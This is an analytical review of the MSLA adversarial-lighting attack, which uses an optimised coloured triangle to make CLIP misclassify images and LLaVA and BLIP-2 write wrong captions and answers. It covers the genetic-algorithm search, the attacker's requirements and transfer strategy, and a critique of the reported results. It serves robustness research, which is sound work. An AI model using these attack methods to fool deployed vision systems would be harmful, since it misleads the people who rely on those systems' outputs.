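| Confident and right: cup 95% | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Uncertain: cup 20%, 79 others about 1% each | −1.6 | 4.0 | −5.6 |
| Confident and wrong: bowl 95%, cup 0.06% | −7.3 | 0.4 | −7.7 |

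The confident error has the lowest score of the three, but an even spread over all 80 labels would score −8.8, so the formula can rank general confusion above a confident mistake. This ranking has little direct effect, because the score only guides the search until a triangle makes CLIP choose a wrong label, at which point the search stops.

The score does not always show how close a triangle is to changing CLIP's answer. Suppose one triangle leaves CLIP with 50 per cent for the correct label, "cup", 49 per cent for "bowl" and 1 per cent for everything else. Another leaves 40 per cent for "cup" and spreads the other 60 per cent evenly over 79 labels. The first triangle scores −1.5 and the second −4.2, so the search, which favours lower scores, picks the second. But the first is much closer to changing the answer. With CLIP's usual scale factor of 100, the cosine similarity for "cup" is only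 about 0.0002 above that for "bowl" in the first case, while in the second it is about 0.04 above that for the nearest wrong label.

In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) used a score without this problem for a digital attack that alters only the pixels along two crossing diagonal lines. For untargeted attacks, the score's main term is the correct label's scaled cosine similarity minus that of the strongest wrong label. This margin is negative exactly when CLIP makes a mistake. They used gradients to reduce it, but a gradient-free search could use the same score.

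### Does the formula include CLIP's scale factor?

Zhao and colleagues calculate the similarity between the image and each label, then apply a softmax. They do not say whether the similarity already includes CLIP's factor of 100. Without that factor, neither term of the score would work as intended.

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical CLIP cosines of about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair. If the correct label has a cosine of 0.3 and the other 79 labels have 0.1, a softmax without a scale factor gives the correct label 1.5 per cent and each wrong one about 1.2 per cent. An attack that lowered the correct label's cosine to 0.1 would only reduce its share to 1.25 per cent. The entropy would be almost at its maximum before the attack, so the second term of the score would contribute almost nothing.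 With the factor of 100, the correct label starts at almost 100 per cent.

The factor also makes the search concentrate on the few wrong labels that could plausibly win. With it, a wrong label whose cosine is 0.05 below that of the strongest rival has less than 1 per cent of the rival's influence on the result. Without it, all 79 wrong labels count almost equally.

Zhao and colleagues probably did use the factor of 100. In *XSPA*, Hu and colleagues explicitly divide the cosines by CLIP's temperature, and four of that paper's nine authors also worked on MSLA. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the temperature as 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the cosines by 100. Still, anyone reproducing MSLA from its published formulas alone would have to guess whether to include the factor.

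### How the search breeds better triangles

MSLA uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. The search works as follows:

1. Draw 50 random sets of the nine numbers. Paint each triangle onto its own copy of the photograph, run CLIP on the copies and calculate the scores.
2. Select parents by tournament. The program picks a few triangles at random and keeps the one with the lowest score, then repeats this until it has enough parents. A mediocre triangle can still get through if it meets only worse ones, which keeps some variety in the population.
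3. Combine pairs of parents by exchanging some of their numbers, a step called crossover. A small orange triangle on the cup's handle and a large green one on the table might produce a small green triangle on the handle. The crossover rate is 0.8, so most pairs exchange numbers and the rest pass theirs on unchanged.
4. Make occasional random changes to the position, radius, angles or colour. The rate for these mutations is 0.1. They can introduce values that none of the first 50 triangles had.
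5. Score the new triangles and return to step 2.

The search ends when CLIP's top label is no longer the correct one, or after 200 generations. Each generation has 50 triangles, so the search runs at most about 10,000 evaluations per image.

This is more than twice ITA's maximum, but each evaluation takes far less computation because MSLA paints a triangle instead of relighting the whole picture with a diffusion model. The vectors for the 80 labels don't change, so the program needs to compute them only once.

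Zhao and colleagues do not report how many evaluations their attacks used on average, but their results set a lower limit, because the attack must have used its whole budget on every image that CLIP still labelled correctly at the end. For EVA-CLIP, the most resistant of the four CLIP models they tested, that was 36 per cent of the images. The average was therefore at least about 3,600 evaluations per image, even if every other attack succeeded immediately. For OpenAI's CLIP, which still labelled 11 per cent of the images correctly, the lower limit is about 1,100. The shadow attack needed only about a hundred on average against the much smaller sign classifiers it was tested on.

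Stopping the search at the first error saves time but can leave the wrong label only slightly ahead of the correct one, such as 31 per cent for "bowl" and 30 per cent for "cup". Hu and Shi instead minimised the average confidence in the correct label over random changes in brightness, position and colour. MSLA's published objective uses a single version of the image.

### What the attacker needs

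To run this search against a model directly, an attacker needs:

- the probability of every label, because the entropy term uses all of them
- the list of labels that the model chooses from
- the correct label, which a person can usually supply by looking at the scene
- a picture of the scene from roughly the target camera's position
- a way to run the model on thousands of edited copies of that picture

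The last requirement would be hard to meet with, say, a security camera that sends its pictures to a private server. If the owner offered remote access, they could easily notice up to 10,000 nearly identical pictures with a moving triangle in the logs. A transfer attack from a public CLIP model is more realistic. The attacker would then have all the probabilities, but might have to guess the target's label list.

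Zhao and colleagues made the attack images with CLIP-type encoders and then showed those images to LLaVA and BLIP-2. They did not run the search on these two models, which generate text and have no fixed list of labels to score.

### How transparency and size affect the attack

Zhao and colleagues varied α and γ to see how strong and how large the triangle had to be. In this test, they used the probability of the correct label as the score, without the logarithm or entropy. The attack success rate rose with both α and γ on all four versions of CLIP. It stayed low with α below 0.3, was much higher at 0.5 and levelled off towards 0.7.

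The attack's effect was limited at a radius setting of γ = 0.1 and increased substantially at 0.2. It grew further at 0.3, but Zhao and colleagues thought the triangle then looked too much like something blocking the view. Because area grows with the square of the radius, these three settings allow triangles of up to 1.3, 5.2 and 11.7 per cent of a square image.

Hu and Shi measured a similar effect on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their triangles fooled it on 22.6 per cent of the photographs at an intensity of 0.1, 57.6 per cent at 0.3 and 87.9 per cent at 0.6. The rate rose more slowly after that, reaching 96.8 per cent at 0.9.

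Zhao and colleagues settled on α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 as a compromise between strength and a natural appearance, but they report no measurement of how natural the images look. They otherwise followed the test protocol of Liu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o rate the naturalness of their images on a four-point scale. Without such a rating for MSLA, or preferably a test with people, it is hard to judge whether a half-opaque triangle would pass as ordinary light.

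### Does the scoring formula matter?

Zhao and colleagues also compared three versions of the score on the same 300 photographs. The table gives the percentage that each CLIP model still labelled correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| CLIP model | No attack | p_true alone | With logarithm | Logarithm and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 44 | 31 | 29 |
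| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 53 | 39 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 16 | 13 | 11 |

Adding the entropy term lowers accuracy by another two to five percentage points, or roughly 6 to 15 photographs. Accuracy drops on all four models, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, but the paper reports no repeated runs. Some variation between runs is normal because the genetic algorithm starts from random triangles.

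The larger improvement from the logarithm is puzzling. Zhao and colleagues explain that the logarithm remains sensitive when the correct label's probability is already small. That would matter for a method that uses the size of the score, but a tournament depends only on which score is lower. A triangle with a lower p_true also has a lower log(p_true + ε), so the two versions should select the same parents and, apart from chance, perform equally well. Chance could explain the three-point difference on OpenAI's CLIP, but it is unlikely to explain differences of 12 to 14 points on all the other models. Either the program does something that the published description leaves out, or the runs differed in some other way.

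A comparison with random triangles would be more informative, but the MSLA paper does not include one. Hu and Shi made this comparison for their own attack and found that, at an intensity of 0.6, random triangles fooled ResNet-50 on 79.9 per cent of the photographs, only eight points less than optimised ones. For ITA, random lighting alone caused about half of the accuracy loss on OpenCLIP. MSLA's first generation is 50 random triangles, so counting the photographs CLIP gets wrong at that stage would show how much the remaining 199 generations add.

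## How often does the light make CLIP misclassify an image?

When MSLA's triangle was digitally added to the test images, CLIP misclassified 64 to 89 per cent of them, depending on the version of CLIP. In each case, Zhao and colleagues ran the search against the same model they then tested.

### The test and the scores

Liu and colleagues tested ITA on 300 photographs, ten for each of 30 COCO categories. They chose images that show the object clearly. CLIP has to pick the right label from all 80 COCO categories, so random guessing would be right 1.25 per cent of the time.

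The four versions of CLIP share a design but differ in training data and size. OpenCLIP has a base-size image encoder (ViT-B/16), Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's own CLIP have a large one (ViT-L/14), and EVA-CLIP has a giant one (ViT-G/14). The table gives the percentage of images that each version labelled correctly.

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
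| Natural light attack | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow attack | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| ITA, random lights | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| ITA, optimised lights | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| MSLA | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

All rows except the last come from Liu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues leave out the random lights and give the other figures exactly as Liu and colleagues published them, so they probably copied those figures rather than rerunning the earlier attacks. If they prepared the images or worded the labels differently, that could explain part of the gap between MSLA and ITA.

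The test also counts only one label per photograph as correct, although COCO photographs often contain several kinds of object. If a triangle on a cup leads CLIP to answer "dining table", the test counts an error even when the cup is on a dining table.

### Percentage points, relative falls and sampling error

MSLA reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 93 to 11 per cent. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points, or 88 per cent of its original value, and CLIP mislabelled 89 per cent of the images under the attack. Any of these last three figures could be called an "attack success rate".

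| MSLA result | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 68 | 75 | 62 | 82 |
| Fall relative to original accuracy | 70% | 77% | 63% | 88% |
| Images wrong after the attack | 71% | 77% | 64% | 89% |

The text of the MSLA paper understates the attack's effect compared with its own table. Zhao and colleagues write that accuracy fell by "nearly 60%" on OpenCLIP, Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP, but the table shows larger falls on all three, in both percentage points and relative terms. They also give the success rate on OpenAI's CLIP as 82 per cent, which is the fall in percentage points. The attack succeeded on about 88 per cent of the images that the model had previously labelled correctly.

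Liu and colleagues use yet another measure. They report a 54 per cent success rate for ITA on OpenCLIP, which is the share of all images with a wrong label after the attack. That share includes the 3 per cent that OpenCLIP got wrong without any attack, so accuracy fell by 51 points.

With 300 photographs, the 95 per cent margin of error on a measured accuracy p is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 300)

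For MSLA, this gives about 5 points either way on OpenCLIP, Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP, and about 4 on OpenAI's CLIP. MSLA leads ITA by 17 points on OpenCLIP, plus or minus about 8, and by 40 to 48 points on the other three models. Chance differences in which photographs were tested can't explain gaps that large.

The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, but ten pictures of bananas may share a weakness. If the attack always worked on either all ten pictures in a category or none of them, the test would effectively contain only 30 cases, and the margin of error on OpenCLIP's 29 per cent would grow to about 16 points. The true margin is probably between the formula's figure and 16 points.

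Results on these 300 images may also not carry over to other photographs. Zhao and colleagues report no results on other images, but Hu and colleagues tested *XSPA*, their attack with two crossing lines, on two larger sets. With 1,000 COCO images instead of the 300, the error rate rose from 59 to 79 per cent on OpenAI's CLIP and from 39 to 53 on Meta-CLIP, but fell from 70 to 62 on OpenCLIP and from 36 to 29 on EVA-CLIP. On 1,000 ImageNet images, error rates were between 85 and almost 100 per cent.

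Some of these shifts may come from differences in which images were counted. A figure such as 79.01 per cent is impossible with exactly 1,000 images, so Hu and colleagues may have left some out, perhaps those that CLIP misclassified before the attack. Even so, results for the same model changed by 20 points, which is a good reason not to treat MSLA's 11 per cent as a fixed property of OpenAI's CLIP.

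### How much does the search contribute?

In ITA's tests, random lighting lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 26 points, while optimised lighting lowered it by 51. The drops were 17 and 34 points for Meta-CLIP, 5 and 14 for EVA-CLIP, and 26 and 42 for OpenAI's CLIP. So a large part of ITA's effect comes from relighting the picture at all, and optimising the lights adds the rest.

Even the random figure may not measure sensitivity to light alone, because IC-Light, the image generator that ITA uses, repaints the whole photograph and can alter textures and small details. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by having IC-Light repaint each photograph with its original lighting, but they compare only untouched, randomly relit and optimised images.

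Random changes accounted for an even larger share of the accuracy loss in an attack that simulates creases. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) distorted the same 300 photographs as if they were printed on crumpled cloth or paper. Random wrinkles lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 45 points, and wrinkles chosen by a genetic algorithm, with up to 350 attempts per image, lowered it by 54. On the other three models, random wrinkles caused 72 to 78 per cent of the drop that the algorithm achieved.

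MSLA has no such baseline, and its search is much longer, trying up to about 10,000 triangles per photograph. If only one random triangle in 10,000 fooled CLIP on a given photograph, drawing 10,000 at random would still produce at least one that worked 63 per cent of the time. Low accuracy under MSLA therefore means that the search can find a triangle that fools CLIP for most of the photographs. It is weak evidence of how often a coloured light that happened to fall on the scene would cause an error.

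The accuracy figures also don't measure how visible each attack is. In the ITA test, GPT-4o rated the original photographs 3.65 out of 4 for naturalness and the optimised images 2.11 to 2.17. This rating also reflects physical consistency and how likely the image is to be an attack. On OpenCLIP, ITA scored 2.11, the same as the shadow attack and lower than the natural light attack's 2.32, although Liu and colleagues call ITA's score high. Randomly relit images scored higher than optimised ones on all four models, so part of the search's strength came from making the images look less natural.

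Without such a score for MSLA, nobody can compare it with ITA at the same level of visibility. A half-opaque triangle of any colour might cause more errors than soft relighting just because it is more obvious.

A GPT-4o rating alone would not settle the matter, though. The crossed lines of the X-shaped attack scored 2.71 to 2.89, well above ITA's relit scenes, even though people don't expect to see an X across a photograph. The rating seems to depend more on how small a change is than on how plausible it is. Hu and colleagues call the X imperceptible in the abstract of *XSPA*, but they say in the appendix that their evidence does not support this in general and that their study with human viewers is incomplete.

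### Is the triangle acting as light, as a cover or as an object?

The triangle could make CLIP misclassify an image in at least three ways. It could change the object's apparent lighting. It could hide part of the object, as a sticker would. Or CLIP could classify the triangle itself as something on the list of labels, such as a kite.

Hiding part of a picture can also lower CLIP's accuracy, even without a lighting attack. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes, without optimising their position. They raised the covered share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, averaged CLIP's accuracy over all the steps and divided by its accuracy on uncovered pictures. On this measure, one large model kept about 79 per cent of its accuracy when the grey formed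 large connected areas or blocks, but only about 61 per cent when it was scattered as fine rain or snow. With around 80 per cent of the picture covered, vertical bars lowered the model's accuracy by 21.6 points and rain streaks lowered it by 60.2.

MSLA's triangle is a single half-transparent patch that covers at most about 5 per cent of the image. By van Woerden and colleagues' results, a randomly placed grey triangle of that size should do little harm. The comparison is limited because covering 5 per cent of the image affects a small object more than a vehicle that fills the frame. The search can also place the triangle over the part of the object that CLIP relies on most. Even so, the loss of visible area alone is unlikely to explain falls of 62 to 82 points.

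In *XSPA*, Hu and colleagues also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 67 points without using light, almost exactly as much as MSLA did. They changed only 1,532 pixels in a 384 × 384 image, or about 1.04 per cent. No colour value could move by more than a quarter of its range, so the lines of changed pixels hide very little of the image. The attack uses gradients and can set each pixel separately, so it has 4,596 values to choose, while MSLA has nine.

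The X shape was not important. Moving its centre or changing the angle of its arms made little difference, whereas wider or denser lines raised the success rate sharply. In a further test on OpenCLIP, Hu and colleagues let the attack change the same number of pixels wherever the gradients were largest. This caused errors on 95 per cent of the images, compared with 87 per cent for the X. In their main results, which used different settings, the X's error rate on the same model and photographs was 17 points lower, so a gap of that size between two attacks may partly reflect how well each was tuned.

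The wrinkles in *When Surfaces Lie* both bend the picture and shade it. The program multiplies each pixel's brightness by a factor that depends on the height of the wrinkle there, and the allowed settings let that factor range from 0.4 to 1.2. Most of the picture therefore gets darker, in some places by more than half. The paper compares large, medium and small wrinkles but never tests the bending without the shading, so we can't tell how much of the 54-point fall on OpenCLIP came from bending and how much from shading.

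The same problem affects *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, in which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined simulated rain streaks with soft spots of light like those in ITA. Their program halves the brightness everywhere the spots don't reach. They report that both the streaks and the lighting contribute to the errors.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
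|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured triangle (MSLA) | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |
| X-shaped lines | 30 | 61 | 64 | 41 |
| Wrinkles and shading, random | 52 | 68 | 75 | 53 |
| Wrinkles and shading, optimised | 43 | 58 | 66 | 42 |
| Rain and spots of light | 35 | 42 | 58 | 54 |

Chengyin Hu and Yiwei Wei co-wrote all four papers in this table, and all four repeat the baseline scores from the ITA paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. If the scores are accurate, CLIP fails under many kinds of optimised change, whether or not the change resembles lighting. MSLA's results are at least as consistent with this general weakness as with a special sensitivity to light.

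A few extra runs on the same 300 photographs could separate the explanations for MSLA:

- A grey triangle with the same corners and opacity as the successful one would show how much comes from covering the object.
- The successful triangle on a picture of an empty wall would show whether CLIP calls it a kite or an umbrella when there is no other object to name.
- A triangle that can only brighten the pixels beneath it would show how much of the effect real light could reproduce.

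The MSLA paper contains none of these. Even a count of each wrong label would help. If "kite" and "umbrella" made up most of the 89 per cent on OpenAI's CLIP, the model would mainly be labelling the triangle, and the attack would be more like a sticker than a change of lighting.

### What the heatmaps show

Zhao and colleagues offer heatmaps as evidence of how the attack works. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which computes the gradient of one label's score with respect to the features in a layer of the network, then highlights the parts of the image whose features raise that score the most.

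In one example, OpenCLIP's heatmap for the original photograph is centred on a banana. After the attack, it is centred on the wheel of a cart, and the model labels the image "bicycle". In another, Meta-CLIP's heatmap moves from a bed to the wall behind it, and the label changes to "kite". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lit triangle attracts and disrupts the models' attention.

The banana example has at least two possible explanations. The triangle may have disrupted the banana's features, leaving the wheel as the strongest evidence for any label. Or the triangle may have made the wheel look more like part of a bicycle. Either would move the heatmap to the wheel. In the bed example, if the coloured triangle fell on the wall, CLIP may have mistaken it for a kite.

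The maps from before and after the attack are also hard to compare. Each Grad-CAM map is computed for one label, and Zhao and colleagues do not say which label they used for the second map. If they used the new answer, they compared a map for "banana" with a map for "bicycle", and these could highlight different places even in the unedited photograph. Using "banana" for both would be a fairer test of whether the attack moved the evidence for the correct answer.

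Heatmaps shift in similar ways under changes other than a triangle of light. Hu and colleagues show them spreading out or moving to the background under the X-shaped attack, and the wrinkle attack has a similar effect. Van Woerden and colleagues found such shifts without any optimisation. When random grey rain covered 20 per cent of a picture, CLIP's heatmap began to spread from the vehicle to the background, and at 70 per cent most of it lay outside the vehicle. When they hid one side of the picture behind a solid grey area, the heatmap stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. A heatmap that leaves the object therefore shows that the model is no longer focusing on the object, but it doesn't show whether light was the cause.

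The published heatmaps are also just a few chosen examples. COCO includes object outlines, so Zhao and colleagues could have measured what share of each heatmap fell inside the correct object, before and after the attack, for all 300 photographs. To establish a cause, they would have to change the image and see whether the answer changed, for instance by moving the triangle off the banana or painting over the cart's wheel. If the model still answered "bicycle" without the wheel, the explanation suggested by the heatmap would be wrong.

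### Do larger models resist better?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models with more parameters may be slightly more resilient, because ITA lowered the accuracy of the small OpenCLIP by 51 points, of Meta-CLIP by 34 and of the giant EVA-CLIP by 14. Their comparison leaves out OpenAI's CLIP, which is the same size as Meta-CLIP and lost 42 points. It fits the pattern, but it also shows that two models of the same size can differ by 8 points.

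MSLA breaks the pattern. EVA-CLIP lost the least, at 62 points, but the smallest model lost 68 and the two large ones lost 75 and 82. The 7-point difference in final accuracy between EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP is within the margin of error for two samples of 300, although comparing the results photograph by photograph might show a real difference. The order is similar under the shadow attack, where EVA-CLIP lost 3 points, OpenCLIP 13, OpenAI's CLIP 14 and Meta-CLIP 16.

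EVA-CLIP's advantage is fairly consistent. It also lost the least of the four models under the wrinkle and X-shaped attacks, and was only one point behind OpenAI's CLIP under the rain attack. But it is only one model, and its training data and method also differ from the others', so its size may not be the reason. Those other differences can matter a lot. OpenAI's CLIP and Meta-CLIP are both ViT-L/14 models, but OpenAI's lost 11 points more to wrinkles, 15 more to the X and 17 fewer to rain.

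Comparing models of different sizes from the same family is a better test, and van Woerden and colleagues did this with their grey shapes. In the CLIPA family, the average robustness score rose from 65.1 to 72.0 per cent as the image encoder grew from 304 million to 1.85 billion parameters. In the PE-Core family, it rose from 56.0 to 76.6 per cent as the encoder grew from 90 million to 1.88 billion. Most of the larger versions also took in higher-resolution images, which may account for some of the gain.

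The training method mattered about as much as model size. A PE-Core model with 320 million parameters scored 71.8 per cent, about the same as the CLIPA model almost six times its size. These figures are for unoptimised grey shapes. Even the giant EVA-CLIP's score fell from 98 to 36 per cent against a search that can try thousands of triangles on each photograph.

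## What happens to captions and answers from LLaVA and BLIP-2?

The images that MSLA optimised to fool CLIP also misled models that write text. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in answering questions fell from 68 per cent to 24 per cent, and that of one version of BLIP-2 fell from 63 per cent to 6 per cent. Caption scores fell less, by between a fifth and two-fifths. All of these tests were digital rather than physical.

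### The same pictures, shown to other models

Zhao and colleagues reused the pictures from the classification test. They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, a version of BLIP-2, and OpenFlamingo (an open reimplementation of DeepMind's Flamingo) on the pictures made to attack OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. They tested a larger BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP on the pictures made to attack EVA-CLIP. Liu and colleagues had tested ITA in the same way.

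*Transfer* can mean two different things here. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) separates them: the disturbance has to carry over from the attacker's encoder to the victim's, and then it has to survive everything between the victim's encoder and the finished text. Zhao and colleagues gave each model pictures made against its own type of encoder, so their test mostly skips the first of these steps. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses would face both, and should expect a lower success rate. (The match may not be exact even here. LLaVA-1.5 uses the CLIP version that accepts 336-pixel images, and Zhao and colleagues do not say which version they attacked.)

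Swapping the two sets of pictures would have been an easy test. If LLaVA-1.5 did just as badly on the triangles made to attack EVA-CLIP, the shared encoder would explain little of the result.

One clear advantage of attacking only the encoder is that the same picture can spoil both captions and answers. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *VEAttack* that an image optimised with gradients to ruin a model's captions did little harm to its answers, and vice versa. Their own attack damages both tasks by adding faint noise that changes the encoder's features as much as possible, without using any caption or question. MSLA doesn't use captions or questions either.

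### From altered features to a false sentence

MSLA's score depends only on CLIP's single vector for the whole picture, which comes from an extra token, the class token. LLaVA uses the vectors for individual patches, called patch tokens, so the search never measured the vectors LLaVA receives.

According to Mei and colleagues, this should make an attack much weaker. They compare noise aimed at the class token with noise that changes the patch tokens directly by the same amount. The ratio between the resulting changes in the language model's input is at most about

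3 / √n

where n is the number of patches. For a ViT-L/14 with 256 patches, that is 3/16, or less than a fifth.

But their analysis is about noise too faint to see. MSLA's triangle contributes half the colour of every pixel it covers, so it changes the patch tokens underneath regardless of the search objective. Much of the damage to LLaVA therefore plausibly comes from having a conspicuous triangle on or near the object, and less from the exact values the search found.

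The layer between the encoder and the language model gives little protection. In the original LLaVA, this layer is a single matrix W. Mei and colleagues prove that if the patch tokens change by at least Δ, the visual tokens change by at least σ · Δ, where σ is the smallest factor by which W scales the length of any vector. The proof assumes that σ is above zero, in which case W could shrink the disturbance a great deal but can't erase it. The proof does not cover the two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5 or the Q-Former in BLIP-2. A change in the visual tokens also does not guarantee a change in the text.

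The language model then writes one token at a time. Treating tokens as words for simplicity, the probability of a whole caption is

p(word 1 | image, prompt) × p(word 2 | word 1, image, prompt) × …

Suppose a lighting attack alters the visual tokens for a photograph of a tyre, so that the language model gives "umbrella" a probability of 52 per cent and "tyre" 48 per cent. A model that always picks the most likely word writes "umbrella", then bases each later word on both "umbrella" and the image. The caption doesn't show the reader that "tyre" was almost as likely. The attack doesn't change the language model's grammar or vocabulary, so the false caption reads as smoothly as a true one.

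Zhao and colleagues infer this path from the outputs. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) uses a more direct method, recording the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, at every layer while it processes attacked COCO images. A technique called the logit lens then converts each vector into a ranking of words, as if the model had to produce its next word at that point. Applied to pictures from MSLA, this method could show whether "umbrella" already outranks "tyre" when the visual tokens enter the language model, or overtakes it later.

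### The scores

GPT-4 graded the captions for consistency and the answers for correctness. Liu and colleagues wrote a separate grading prompt for each task and converted both scores to percentages. The captions were probably graded in whole numbers out of ten, because 30 of the 36 caption scores in the two papers are possible averages of such grades over 300 pictures.

Caption consistency, in per cent (B stands for billion parameters):

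| Model | Original | ITA, random lights | ITA, optimised | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 78.60 | 69.04 | 63.73 | 56.23 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 72.10 | 69.19 | 61.60 | 56.33 |
| OpenFlamingo (3B) | 70.20 | 66.37 | 53.93 | 41.73 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L (3.4B) | 75.10 | 67.40 | 60.93 | 53.88 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP (4.1B) | 74.96 | 69.50 | 62.01 | 49.89 |
| InstructBLIP (4.1B) | 76.50 | 69.03 | 63.20 | 59.43 |

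Correct answers, in per cent:

| Model | Original | ITA, random lights | ITA, optimised | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 68 | 59 | 48 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 64 | 50 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo (3B) | 45 | 40 | 19 | 3 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L (3.4B) | 63 | 48 | 38 | 6 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP (4.1B) | 54 | 51 | 33 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP (4.1B) | 68 | 57 | 44 | 15 |

MSLA has the lowest score in every row, often by a wide margin. But as with classification, Zhao and colleagues seem to have copied every column except MSLA from Liu and colleagues, since the two papers' scores for the original photographs match to the second decimal.

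Copying scores matters more here than it did for classification, because a caption score depends on the prompt and the version of GPT-4 used for grading, and an answer score also depends on the questions. If any of these differed between the two research groups, LLaVA-1.5's fall from 68 to 24 reflects the change in test as well as the effect of the triangle. ITA's falls don't have this problem, because one group produced both scores in each comparison.

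The number of questions is also unclear. Every answer score is a whole number, which could be due to rounding or could mean there were only 100 questions. The margin of error on a score of 24 per cent is about 5 points with 300 questions and 8 with 100. Both are far too small to explain a fall of 44 points.

### What kinds of mistakes do the models make?

Zhao and colleagues describe the results as severe hallucinations, but their published examples include several different kinds of error:

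| Type of error | Correct description or answer | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object in a caption | a tyre | a pink umbrella |
| Wrong object in a caption | a swan | a kite |
| Wrong count | 3 | "There are about 100 bears" |
| Reversed yes or no (is the pizza on wood?) | No | Yes |
| Misread clock | 12:43 | 3:00 |

The umbrella and the kite are, strictly speaking, hallucinations, because neither is in the scene. A coloured triangle could resemble either one, and "kite" was one of CLIP's wrong labels in the classification test. These captions are consistent with the model naming the triangle itself.

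That idea can't explain the bear count. The model would count four if it mistook the triangle for a bear, or two if the triangle hid one. An answer of "about 100" suggests that the model stopped distinguishing individual animals and gave a number that sounds right for a group. The clock may be a similar case, since a model could answer with a round hour without reading the hands.

The pizza is the weakest example because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, and a coloured patch could make the table's material hard for a person to identify too.

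Neither paper counts how often each type of error occurs, and caption consistency and CIDEr both measure more than hallucination. Mei and colleagues also tested with POPE, a benchmark made up of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. Asking the models the same kind of question about the MSLA pictures would show how often they report objects that are absent.

### Do questions suffer more because they need finer detail?

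Zhao and colleagues argue that answering a question depends more than captioning does on visual grounding (tying words to exact places in the image) and on combining details from the picture and the text. The examples with the bears and the clock make this plausible, because someone can write a decent caption for a clock without reading the time.

But the same mistake can lower the answer score more than the caption score. Suppose a model mistakes a bowl on a wooden table for a sink. Its caption, "a sink on a wooden table", still gets the table right and might score 5 out of 10. If the question is "What is on the table?", the answer "a sink" scores 0.

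LLaVA-1.5 lost 28 per cent of its caption score and 65 per cent of its correct answers. Partial credit for captions could account for the entire gap. If the triangle spoiled the same 65 per cent of pictures for both tasks, each spoiled caption would need to lose only 44 per cent of its grade to produce those figures.

The weaker attacks provide a better test. If questions need finer detail, they should suffer more than captions even when the disturbance is mild. The averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores, are:

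| Attack | Points lost on captions | Points lost on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural light attack | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Shadow attack | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ITA, random lights | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| ITA, optimised lights | 13.7 | 22.8 |
| MSLA | 21.7 | 46.3 |

Caption and answer scores fall by about the same amount under the two mildest attacks and diverge only as the attacks get stronger. This is expected, because a right-or-wrong score doesn't change until an answer flips, while a graded score can drop by a point or so. However, the differences in the first two rows are too small to rule out chance.

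Other scoring methods reverse the order, with captions suffering more than answers. Mei and colleagues report that their attack reduced caption scores by 94.5 per cent and question-answering scores by 75.7 per cent. They graded captions with CIDEr, which can fall almost to zero, while a model under attack can still answer some questions correctly by chance. LightD also reduced CIDEr scores by a larger proportion than correct answers for both BLIP and BLIP-2 on COCO. These attacks differ from MSLA, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that question answering does not always suffer more than captioning.

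One result does favour the finer-detail explanation. EVA-CLIP still classified 36 per cent of the pictures correctly after the attack. If InstructBLIP had kept its usual accuracy of 68 per cent on those pictures and failed on all the others, it would have scored about 24 per cent, but it scored 15. The same calculation gives 19 per cent for the BLIP-2 model with the same type of encoder, which scored 10. So the triangles seem to have caused wrong answers even on some pictures that CLIP still classified correctly.

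That conclusion holds only if Zhao and colleagues asked the questions about all 300 pictures, including those on which the search failed, and they do not say whether they did. Separate scores for different types of question would be more convincing. If fine detail is the reason, the attack should turn right answers into wrong ones less often for "What animal is this?" than for "How many are there?"

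### Do smaller models suffer more?

Both groups suggest that larger models resist the attacks better. For captions, Zhao and colleagues cite the losses of OpenFlamingo (28 points), BLIP-2 (21) and the larger LLaVA-1.6 (about 16). They leave out LLaVA-1.5, which is as large as LLaVA-1.6 but lost 22. For answers, they say model size made no difference.

| Model under MSLA | Caption points lost | Share of caption score | Answer points lost | Share of correct answers |
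|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 22 | 28% | 44 | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 16 | 22% | 38 | 59% |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP (4.1B) | 25 | 33% | 44 | 81% |
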